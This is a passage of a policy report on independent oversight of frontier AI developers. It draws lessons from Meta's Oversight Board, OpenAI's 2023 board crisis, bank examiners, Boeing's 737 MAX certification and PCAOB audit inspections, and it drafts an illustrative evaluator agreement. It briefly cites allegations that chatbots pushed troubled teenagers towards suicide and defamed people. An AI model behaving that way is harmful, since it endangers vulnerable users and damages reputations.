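A similar board for an AI developer would face further difficulties. Meta's Oversight Board took fourteen months to issue its cross-check opinion, which is too long to wait for a ruling on a frontier model. The board can judge Meta's decisions against international human rights law, which has decades of rulings on free expression, but there is no comparable standard for loss of control over AI systems. A panel of lawyers and journalists would therefore need technical evaluators to explain the evidence.

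Meta can promise to follow rulings on posts because no single post matters much to its business. A ruling that stopped the release of a new model could cost an AI developer hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer is much less likely to promise to follow such rulings or to keep that promise.

The oversight board model looks more suitable for complaints about how chatbots treat individual users. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) mentions allegations that AI has pushed troubled teenagers towards suicide and defamed people. A board could examine a sample of such cases, decide whether the company followed its own rules, and order it to correct the wrong in each case. Evaluators who test AI models for dangerous abilities mostly do not do this work. An essay in Just Security proposes that several kinds of watchdog, including oversight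 boards, academic laboratories and councils of users, work together so that no single body has to do everything.

### OpenAI's directors in November 2023

OpenAI's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or anyone else, a power that all the outside panels lacked. They sat on the board of a nonprofit parent that controlled the business. OpenAI's charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes this line alongside similar statements from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

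The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also had a legal right to the company's records but depended heavily on what its managers told them. Helen Toner, a director, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The directors owed investors no duty to maximise profit, but OpenAI could not operate without Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied its computing power. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion.

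On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). A law firm later reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The firm concluded that the directors had been entitled to remove Altman, but that his conduct had not required them to do so.

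Nobody disputed that the directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. They failed because the staff and the main investor could move the business elsewhere, and because they had told neither group enough to win its support. A bylaw might have helped if it had required an outside investigation before any dismissal, let the board suspend the chief executive in the meantime, and required the main findings to be published. The employees would then have had evidence to weigh against their loyalty to Altman and the value of their shares, though they might well have backed him anyway.

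Stokel-Walker reports that an independent trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's directors, and that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when the company went public in November 2026. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors, so there is little precedent. Yoshino and Lemos complained in July that the trustees served only one-year terms and that shareholders kept poorly understood powers to overrule them. The trust has not yet publicly clashed with Anthropic's management.

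### What the cases share and where they differ

Three of the four outside panels broke with their companies over decisions they were not consulted on beforehand: moving Streams to Google, announcing drones for schools, and abandoning fact-checkers. A company writing a mandate naturally lists the decisions it expects to make, but conflicts tend to arise over those it does not expect or does not want to discuss. Listing more topics would only partly solve this. A more useful mandate would require the company to consult the panel on any change that would make the panel's earlier advice out of date.

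Google's council is the exception, since it ended before it had given any advice. It is closer to the OpenAI case than to the other panels, because employees had more influence than the people appointed to oversee the company. Google's staff distrusted the council and helped to end it, while OpenAI's staff brought back a chief executive who had lost the board's trust. Frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, so their staff can put pressure on management that an outside body cannot. But those researchers often own shares, and they may not use that pressure to promote safety. An oversight body that never speaks to the staff is unlikely to have their support when it needs it.

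The bodies had different strengths. DeepMind's reviewers had the best access and the greatest freedom to publish, but no guarantee that they would continue. Meta's board could not make the company answer fully, but it had money in a trust, which helps to explain why it is still working nearly two years after Meta bypassed it. OpenAI's directors had ample legal power but too few allies. The members of Axon's board had little except their reputations and the threat of resigning, which they could carry out only once.

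These cases are a biased sample because they became well known through their conflicts. A board that persuades its company in private leaves outsiders much less to study. Axon followed its own advisers' recommendation to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, but that decision attracted far less attention than the resignations three years later.

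## Inspectors and regulators in conflict with the firms they examined

Google closed its advisory council after nine days, but a bank cannot dismiss the government examiners who work in its offices. Anthropic has let in staff from METR and likens them to these examiners. Inspectors of banks, aircraft and auditors have legal powers that AI evaluators under contract lack, but all three kinds of inspection have failed badly at times.

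### How resident bank examiners work

Several agencies supervise American banks, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Reserve, which oversees the holding companies that own many of them. The OCC's *Large Bank Supervision* (2018), a handbook for examiners, explains that the agency assigns examiners to work full time at the largest banks. These examiners assess how a bank controls its risks, talk regularly to its managers and directors, and require it to correct problems. The OCC periodically moves the examiner in charge to another bank, partly to keep that person objective.

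The law gives bank examiners "prompt and unrestricted access" to a bank's books and records, according to the OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018), and they must be able to speak freely with the bank's staff. If a bank pays another company to run some of its operations, examiners can also read that company's records of the work. The OCC objects to messaging apps that permanently delete staff conversations soon after they take place. A bank that delays access risks an enforcement action, and anyone who obstructs an examination can face criminal prosecution.

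The Federal Reserve has similar powers. The New York Fed (2014), its regional bank on Wall Street, says the firms it supervises must by law provide any information it requests. Its teams for the most important firms each had 12 to 40 people.

METR's staff at Anthropic resemble resident bank examiners in where they work and how much they can read, but they are there because Anthropic agreed to it. During METR's assessment in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could decline individual requests, whereas a bank that refused an examiner's request would be breaking the law.

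### The New York Fed's review of itself

The New York Fed had legal power over the banks it supervised, but it was not a tough supervisor before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, to find out what its supervisors should learn from the crisis. Beim and a group of New York Fed officials produced a report describing a culture in which staff deferred to the banks, feared speaking up and weakened their findings to reach agreement. One supervisor reported seeing colleagues captured by the banks within three weeks of starting the job.

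Beim later told Congress that the New York Fed had suffered from a weak form of regulatory capture. *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, summarises his testimony as being that the New York Fed did not strictly enforce its requirements because it deferred to the firms. The New York Fed says it built his recommendations into a reorganisation that began in 2011, with larger teams, more senior leaders and regular rotation.

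### Carmen Segarra and Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked for several large banks, joined the New York Fed as a senior examiner in October 2011, during that reorganisation. Her first task was to examine the conflict-of-interest policy of the investment bank Goldman Sachs and three deals that had brought the bank bad publicity. Two of her colleagues managed the Fed's relationship with Goldman, and one of them worked on site there.

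The following account comes from Segarra's complaint, which the courts had to treat as true when deciding whether she had a case. In December 2011 Goldman told the examiners that it had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. One relationship manager worried that Goldman would "explode" if its customers found out. In March 2012 the Fed's legal and compliance specialists agreed that the finding belonged in the annual letter to Goldman. On 15 May the relationship managers told Segarra that her finding was not credible and pressed her to change it. She refused, and the New York Fed dismissed her on 23 May.

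The New York Fed rejected her allegations in September 2014, on the day journalists published extracts from meetings she had secretly recorded. It said it had dismissed her solely for her performance. She had worked there for less than seven months and had never been an examiner before. The New York Fed said senior colleagues had taken her concerns about Goldman seriously and passed them to their superiors, and that the facts in her own court filings did not support her claims. It also said that several groups of officials check a finding before it becomes final.

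Such checks are sensible, because one examiner can be wrong and a mistaken finding can badly harm a bank. But outsiders have trouble telling a proper correction from pressure to drop an awkward conclusion. It would help if the supervisor had to keep the examiner's original finding on file, with a signed explanation of any change.

When Segarra sued in October 2013, she attached internal Fed emails and documents from Goldman to her complaint. The next day Gross (2013), a lawyer for the New York Fed, asked the judge to seal them and forbid her from publishing more. He accused her of stealing the documents, and argued that banks share their most sensitive information with examiners because examiners keep it confidential. Since 2006 the law has even let a bank show examiners its lawyers' advice without losing the right to withhold that advice from others.

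AI developers do not have this protection with a private evaluator. If a developer shows METR its lawyers' memo about an incident, it may later have to give the memo to someone who sues it. A developer therefore has a legal reason to withhold some documents that a bank would hand over. But METR can tell the public what it concluded about Anthropic, while bank examiners can publish almost nothing about an individual bank. Examiners can accept secrecy more easily because the agency that receives their findings can order the bank to act.

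In *Segarra v. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al*, the judge, Abrams (2014), ended the case because federal law did not protect what Segarra had done. The law protects a bank examiner who provides information about a possible breach of a "law or regulation". Segarra had measured Goldman against a Federal Reserve advisory letter, which was not binding. It used "should" and never "must", and the Fed had not put it through the public consultation that a binding rule requires. The law also did not protect her refusal to change her finding, because it covers people who provide information. The courts never decided why the New York Fed dismissed her, or whether Goldman had an adequate policy.

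In September 2015, the Second Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of Segarra's suit. *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of N.Y.* (2015) held that she could not sue her three colleagues under the law she had invoked. In a separate order, the court agreed that she had not stated a valid claim against the New York Fed itself.

An AI evaluator's employee could easily end up in a similar position, since many of the standards for frontier developers are voluntary. The evaluator can prevent this by writing employment contracts that protect employees for any finding made in good faith, even one based on a voluntary standard.

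Segarra's dispute was with other Fed staff, and Goldman did not need to pressure her. The staff who had to get along with Goldman every day had a say in what she reported about it. An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill, as METR does, could reduce this problem by having one group negotiate access and another write the conclusions. The first group could correct factual errors in the conclusions but change nothing else.

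### Moving examiners out of the banks

In 2013 an international team advised the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) to stop basing examiners in the biggest banks. The team was made up of regulators from Australia, Canada and Singapore and a former official of the OCC and the International Monetary Fund. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* reports that the team was most concerned about examiners who had been at one bank for more than five years. In a shared office, examiners of different banks could compare what they saw and would be less likely to grow close to one bank's managers. The drawback was that examiners would have to travel, because some large banks are far from any other.

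The team also wanted specialists to be able to work on several banks for shorter periods, which would ease a shortage of skilled staff (OCC 2013). Skilled AI evaluators are also scarce, which is a good argument against barring those embedded at one developer from working at another.

According to a follow-up review that the OCC (2016) also published, its supervision of large banks had become more effective in three years. Under the OCC's handbook, examiners still work full time at the largest banks, so the agency did not give up the practice altogether.

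In 2017 GAO found that the Federal Reserve did not systematically collect data on the jobs its examiners came from and left for, although it needed the data to apply its own rules on moves between the Fed and banks. In a later review, examiners of two banks told GAO they were concerned about managers ignoring other views or changing conclusions without consulting them.

Policy changes can also limit what examiners do with their access. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to focus on faults that significantly threaten a firm's safety and give less priority to shortcomings in procedure or documentation, according to its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). The Fed and two other regulators have since raised the threshold for a supervisory finding. Regulators say that examiners had become preoccupied with minor issues, while critics say that the changes will weaken the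 financial system, according to a Reuters summary in the Miami Herald (2026).

A similar instruction would do more damage in AI. A bank examiner who ignores the paperwork can still measure whether the bank has enough capital to survive its losses, but an AI auditor has no comparable measure of danger.

### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new design, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role. Boeing paid them, and an FAA office of a few dozen people supervised them. The FAA chose which approvals to keep for itself and could hand over more as the project went on.

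The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose down by moving the horizontal surface of the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the surface by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

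The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change to MCAS, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not. Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change. In March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX had asked the training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing how powerful it was becoming.

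Boeing had money at stake in that decision because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud the following year.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

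In its final report of September 2020, the House transportation committee found that at least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about a 2012 simulator session but did not report it to the agency. In that session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within a few seconds. A whistleblower also gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the employees with FAA authority who answered, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

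Official reviews disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the certification documents contained no assessment of MCAS as one complete function. It also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's staff, and thought the FAA would probably have examined MCAS more closely if FAA engineers had fully understood it. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its process and that delegation worked well in general. The House committee, by contrast, accused the FAA of failing in its duty to oversee Boeing.

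In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating approvals to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. At makers of large aircraft, the FAA approves each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees' work can be fined. Before delegating approval of a new kind of safety-critical feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will behave.

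The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. Some opportunities remained, because Boeing still decided these employees' pay and their place in the order of layoffs.

No AI developer's staff hold a regulator's authority in this way, but the White House Accord relies partly on companies' internal safety teams, and the EU's code of practice lets a developer judge first whether a new model can skip outside evaluation. These employees know the models better than any outsider, as Boeing's engineers knew the MAX, but they also depend on the company for their pay.

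The way information was scattered at the FAA is a closer parallel. OpenAI has four outside assessors, each with its own task. If OpenAI changed a model's training after one assessor had finished, another might learn of the change without realising that it undermined the first assessor's conclusion. Developers could be required to send every important change to all their reviewers, and one reviewer could be responsible for judging the whole system.

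Delegation would be riskier in AI than in aviation, however. Boeing could not sell the MAX without the FAA's certificate, whereas no American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Aviation also has a settled standard for acceptable danger, which AI developers' employees lack. A failure that would destroy a large aircraft must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Boeing's staff therefore knew what they had to calculate, although a wrong assumption about pilots made their answer wrong.

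### American audit inspectors and China

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board knew exactly what information it was missing in China but could not get it, whereas the FAA could have demanded the information it lacked about MCAS.

The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, including firms based abroad. It visits the largest every year and the others at least once every three years. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record what the auditors checked and what they found.

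For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities prevented the PCAOB from properly inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing national sovereignty and the risk that working papers would reveal state secrets. A 2013 agreement allowed the PCAOB to request documents in enforcement cases, but it produced little. A 2019 revision of China's securities law then barred people and organisations in China from giving such documents to foreign regulators without official approval, which left audit firms unable to obey both countries' laws.

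Investors kept buying shares in Chinese companies. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $300 million in sales.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban US trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. This put pressure on the listed companies, which wanted American investors' money, although the Chinese authorities were refusing access. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. The Commission then began naming the companies at risk of a ban, including the online retailer Alibaba.

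The PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, twenty months after the law passed. Under the agreement, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, and its staff could see complete, unredacted working papers and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB waited until after this test to announce, on 15 December, that it had obtained complete access. Congress shortened the three-year limit to two years the same month, so a new refusal would have consequences sooner.

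In seven of the eight audits they examined, the inspectors found that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions, so the refusals might have concealed many such failures.

An AI oversight body could follow the same order as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which chose its own sample, used its access and only then declared the access adequate. AI developers and evaluators tend to announce "employee-like access" at the start, before anyone has asked for a document that the company would rather withhold.

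The penalty would be harder to copy. Congress made exclusion from the market the direct consequence of a refusal, whereas a developer that withholds a model from the Commission under the EU's AI Act mainly risks a fine. An American law could make the sale of AI services, or a stock-market listing, conditional on inspection. A listing rule would now apply to Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, but not to a developer that remained private.

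Exclusion also works only on companies that value the market. In August 2022, two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer could similarly keep its strongest model for internal use and sell nothing that required an inspection. If it published a model's weights, people could keep using copies after a ban.

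Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body like the PCAOB for AI, an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation. The government would have the final say over its standards. But the PCAOB's inspectors arrived in Hong Kong with detailed auditing standards and two decades of practice in applying them. Inspectors of AI auditors could check an auditor's independence and records, but would have no such standards for assessing the auditor's judgement of how dangerous a model is.

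Governments may also resist disclosure more strongly than China did over audit papers, since a frontier model can be a military asset as well as a product. The European Commission's binding requests to several Chinese AI developers will be an early test of how much information developers will disclose in return for access to the European market.

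## Handling disputes: escalation, sanctions and a worked agreement

American audit inspectors gained access to China because Congress could shut Chinese companies out of American stock exchanges. An evaluator under contract has no such threat, so it must rely on its contract when a developer says no. Four kinds of dispute are especially likely: the developer may refuse or delay access, reject a finding, remove evidence from a report, or withdraw access altogether.

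### A procedure with deadlines

The developer and the evaluator should agree on a procedure at the start, before either knows what the first dispute will be. The developer would first give its reasons in writing, and senior people from both sides who had not worked on the review would then try to settle the dispute. If they failed, a neutral arbiter would read the secret material and decide. The evaluator could then take an unresolved dispute to a regulator and to the public. The deadlines below are suggestions, counted in working days.

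| Dispute | Clock starts when | Written reasons | Senior review | Arbiter's decision | Notice to a regulator | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access refused or late | The request falls due | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 12 | Day 15, if the evaluator still has no access | Day 20 |
| Contested finding | The developer receives the draft | Day 5 | Day 8 | Day 15, on facts only | Day 1 if the danger is imminent, otherwise day 20 | Day 20, with the developer's reply |
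| Contested redaction | The developer marks the passage | Day 2 | Day 5 | Day 12 | Day 15, with the full text | Day 15, in the report |
| Access withdrawn | The developer gives notice | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 10 | Day 1 | Day 12 |

Late access can do as much harm as a refusal, even if the engineer who sets up accounts is just busy with a release. The agreement should therefore treat silence after the deadline as a refusal. A developer that refuses should have to offer the nearest alternative, as platforms must under the EU's Digital Services Act. A delay of twelve working days is also more than half of the 20 that the EU's code of practice suggests for most outside evaluations, so the agreement should add the lost days to the end of the review.

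The arbiter should have little power over findings. It can establish whether the evaluator tested the right version of a model or misread a log, but its view of how dangerous the model is would only be a third opinion. The evaluator's conclusion should stand, and the developer should be able to publish a reply beside it.

In a dispute over a redaction, the arbiter would read the passage and decide whether the contract allows the developer to remove it. The rest of the report should appear on time even if the arbiter's decision is late. Otherwise a developer could hold up a damaging report by disputing one paragraph.

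Disputes over withdrawn access are the most urgent, because the evaluator may lose its evidence along with its access. The developer should have to preserve the records and let the work continue until the arbiter decides. If the developer suspects a leak, it could suspend one person or account the same day while the rest of the team continues working. The evaluator also needs a lasting right to publish what it has already learned, or the developer could suppress a finding by ending the contract.

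British building contracts offer a precedent for quick decisions. Under a 1996 law, either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. Both sides must comply unless a court or arbitrator later overturns the decision, so work can continue in the meantime. An arbiter for AI reviews would have to be faster, and the parties would need to vet and appoint one before any dispute arose. Few people both understand how frontier models are trained and have no ties to any developer. A retired judge sitting with a technical expert may be easier to find than one person with both legal and technical knowledge.

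### What exists now and what the open letter asks for

Most of this procedure is still a proposal. The terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have published do not specify an arbiter or a timetable for disputes.

| Step | Published arrangements at developers | Laws and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Anthropic gave METR a reason for its redactions in November; no published duty to explain a refusal of access | The Digital Services Act makes platforms justify a refusal of data to researchers |
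| Senior review | None published | The September open letter asks for direct contact with boards |
| Neutral arbiter | None published | The European Commission will discuss disputes over scope at a workshop in January 2027 |
| Notice to a regulator | None published | The FRONTIER Act would send verifiers' reports to the government and the company at the same time |
| Public notice | METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether findings depended on them | The open letter asks for openness about access and terms |

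Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, as did the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The number of signatories later passed 200, according to Transluce. All of them signed in a personal capacity, and several run or work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they would benefit from better terms. The letter sets five minimum conditions:

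- **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and their pay does not depend on what they find. Frontier companies may not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
- **Different viewpoints.** Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access. They can also speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
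- **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering conclusion does not expose evaluators to a vindictive lawsuit or cost them their funding.
- **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and premises as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk candidly with staff one to one.

The letter limits how long a developer has to make redactions, though it doesn't specify a number of days. It allows redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Intellectual property is such a broad category that Anthropic could probably have used it to defend most of what it removed from METR's November assessment, and the letter doesn't name anyone to settle disputes over what the category covers.

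An evaluator may never call in the arbiter if it hopes to be invited back, an incentive that Bak-Coleman raised as a problem with the Forum's checklist. Automatic deadlines would help a little. If a late request automatically goes to senior review on day 2, the evaluator does not have to complain.

Written terms are also harder to abandon than a public promise. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access. The evaluators had no contract entitling them to that access.

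The letter's protection against retaliation covers the evaluators themselves. It does not mention the employees who talk to them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

About two weeks after the letter appeared, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

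OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

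Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that the company reportedly checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research. Redwood had supplied a researcher for METR's inquiry.

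Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they never gave confidential OpenAI information to outsiders, and each describes a different reason for dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. The three's joint letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had access to the mailbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed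 all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied such allegations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI has not published its evidence, and any messages that disappeared can't be used to establish whether the researchers did anything wrong. OpenAI had grounds to worry about security, since Free Press Journal reports that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, even if that person works on safety.

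But the researchers' letter describes a problem that would exist even if OpenAI's suspicions were correct. The company was still developing its rules for outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry, so its staff had to guess what they could say. In the letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A messaging channel that kept records, and a list of topics staff could discuss, would have protected both sides.

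Korbak and colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to narrow outside access. The work with METR continued, and there is no public evidence that the dismissals led to OpenAI's rule requiring assessors to get approval before speaking freely with an employee.

Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October with eleven sets of questions. They asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They also wanted OpenAI to continue its pause on training and testing its most capable models until independent oversight was in place.

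*OpenAI 8: The Right to Warn* recounts a somewhat similar earlier case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher who lost his job in 2024, said the official reason was mainly that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months before. By his account, the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

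### What whistleblower law and internal channels protect

An employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR has much less legal protection than one who takes it to a prosecutor. California's SB 53 protects developers' employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

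Employers in California can dismiss employees for almost any reason, but SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The law would probably cover someone in Korbak's job, but his conversations with METR probably wouldn't count as protected reports.

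A 2016 federal law lets people reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect people who tell a private evaluator, or who report a danger that breaks no law.

The European Union's whistleblower rules are broader. Since August 2026 they have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act inside their organisation or to a public authority. In some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, they also protect people who go to the press. They cover contractors and their workers, which could include an embedded evaluator's staff. But an employee in San Francisco would have trouble relying on the rules in an American court.

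SB 53 also requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report monthly, and its officers and directors at least quarterly. Such a channel can protect the employee without changing what the company does. Casar's letter, citing *The New York Times*, says two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. According to Constantin, the letter says the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Managers could not quietly set such warnings aside if an outside evaluator could read them.

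A developer can fill part of the legal gap by promising not to punish anyone who speaks to its evaluator in good faith. The promise should appear in employees' contracts, because employees may be unable to enforce an agreement between the company and somebody else.

### When a fine deters

Employees' willingness to speak also affects whether fines work, since a regulator can't punish an offence it never hears about. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion saves €100 million by hiding a finding that would have delayed a model. The EU's maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If p is the chance that the regulator both detects and punishes the offence, and the company cares only about its expected profit, the maximum fine deters when:

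p × €600 million > €100 million

The chance therefore has to exceed one in six, or about 17%. A €60 million fine never deters, because even a company certain to pay it would come out €40 million ahead.

This assumes that the company keeps the €100 million after it is caught. If the regulator could also take that money, a €60 million fine would deter the company once the chance of punishment exceeded 62.5%, and the maximum fine of €600 million would do so above about 14%. Delay weakens a fine. If the company keeps the €100 million, values money at 10% a year and expects to pay the maximum fine in five years, that fine is worth about €373 million today, and the threshold rises from 17% to 27%.

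Now suppose that ten employees know about the hidden finding, and that each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

If every report led to the maximum fine, this would be just enough to deter the company. If the company dismissed some employees and the others became so afraid that each had only a 1% chance of reporting, the total chance of a report would fall to about 10% and the company would gain by hiding the finding. These numbers are invented, and a real company would also worry about lawsuits, customers and its own staff. But a company can considerably weaken a fine's deterrent effect by frightening its employees, even if the law stays the same.

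### An illustrative agreement

The agreement below is an illustration and not legal advice. Larkmoor AI, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, and the Tern Institute, its evaluator, are invented. In the agreement, "days" means working days.

1. **Scope.** For two years, Tern reviews Larkmoor's new models, its internal use of them and its safety claims. Tern may report any serious danger it finds, including one that Larkmoor did not ask about.
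2. **Access.** Tern has the same access as Larkmoor's own risk assessors. Larkmoor grants each request within two days or gives written reasons and the nearest alternative. Silence counts as a refusal.
3. **Staff.** Employees may speak to Tern privately, in person or through a messaging system that keeps records. Larkmoor will not punish anyone for doing so in good faith, and puts this promise in their employment contracts.
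4. **Findings.** Tern decides its conclusions. Larkmoor has five days to correct facts and may publish a reply. Tern keeps its original draft.
5. **Redactions.** Larkmoor may remove trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. Each redaction needs a written reason and lapses after a year unless the arbiter renews it. Tern may say what kind of material is missing, whether it accepts the reason and whether its conclusions depend on the material. If a main conclusion does, a second evaluator chosen by the arbiter reads the passage and says publicly whether it supports the conclusion.
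6. **Arbiter.** The parties appoint a retired judge and a technical expert before work begins. The pair read secret material at Larkmoor and rule within seven days. Both sides obey the ruling unless a court overturns it.
7. **Release.** If Tern reports a serious danger, Larkmoor does not release the model until its directors have heard Tern and published their decision with reasons. Tern may publish the finding on the day of release.
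8. **Urgent cases.** When a release is less than ten days away, Larkmoor has one day for each response and the arbiter has two.
9. **Regulators.** Tern may send its full findings to any public authority with power over the matter.
10. **Payment and ending.** Larkmoor pays two years' fees in advance to an independent account holder. It may end the agreement early only if the arbiter finds a serious breach. Tern may announce the ending and publish what it has learned, subject to clause 5.
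11. **Breach.** Larkmoor pays €5 million to charity for each day it disobeys the arbiter.

After 20 days, the payments under clause 11 would equal the €100 million that Larkmoor could save by hiding a finding. A court might refuse to enforce the payments if it thought they were out of proportion to Tern's interest in getting the evidence, so public notice and the regulator would still be important.

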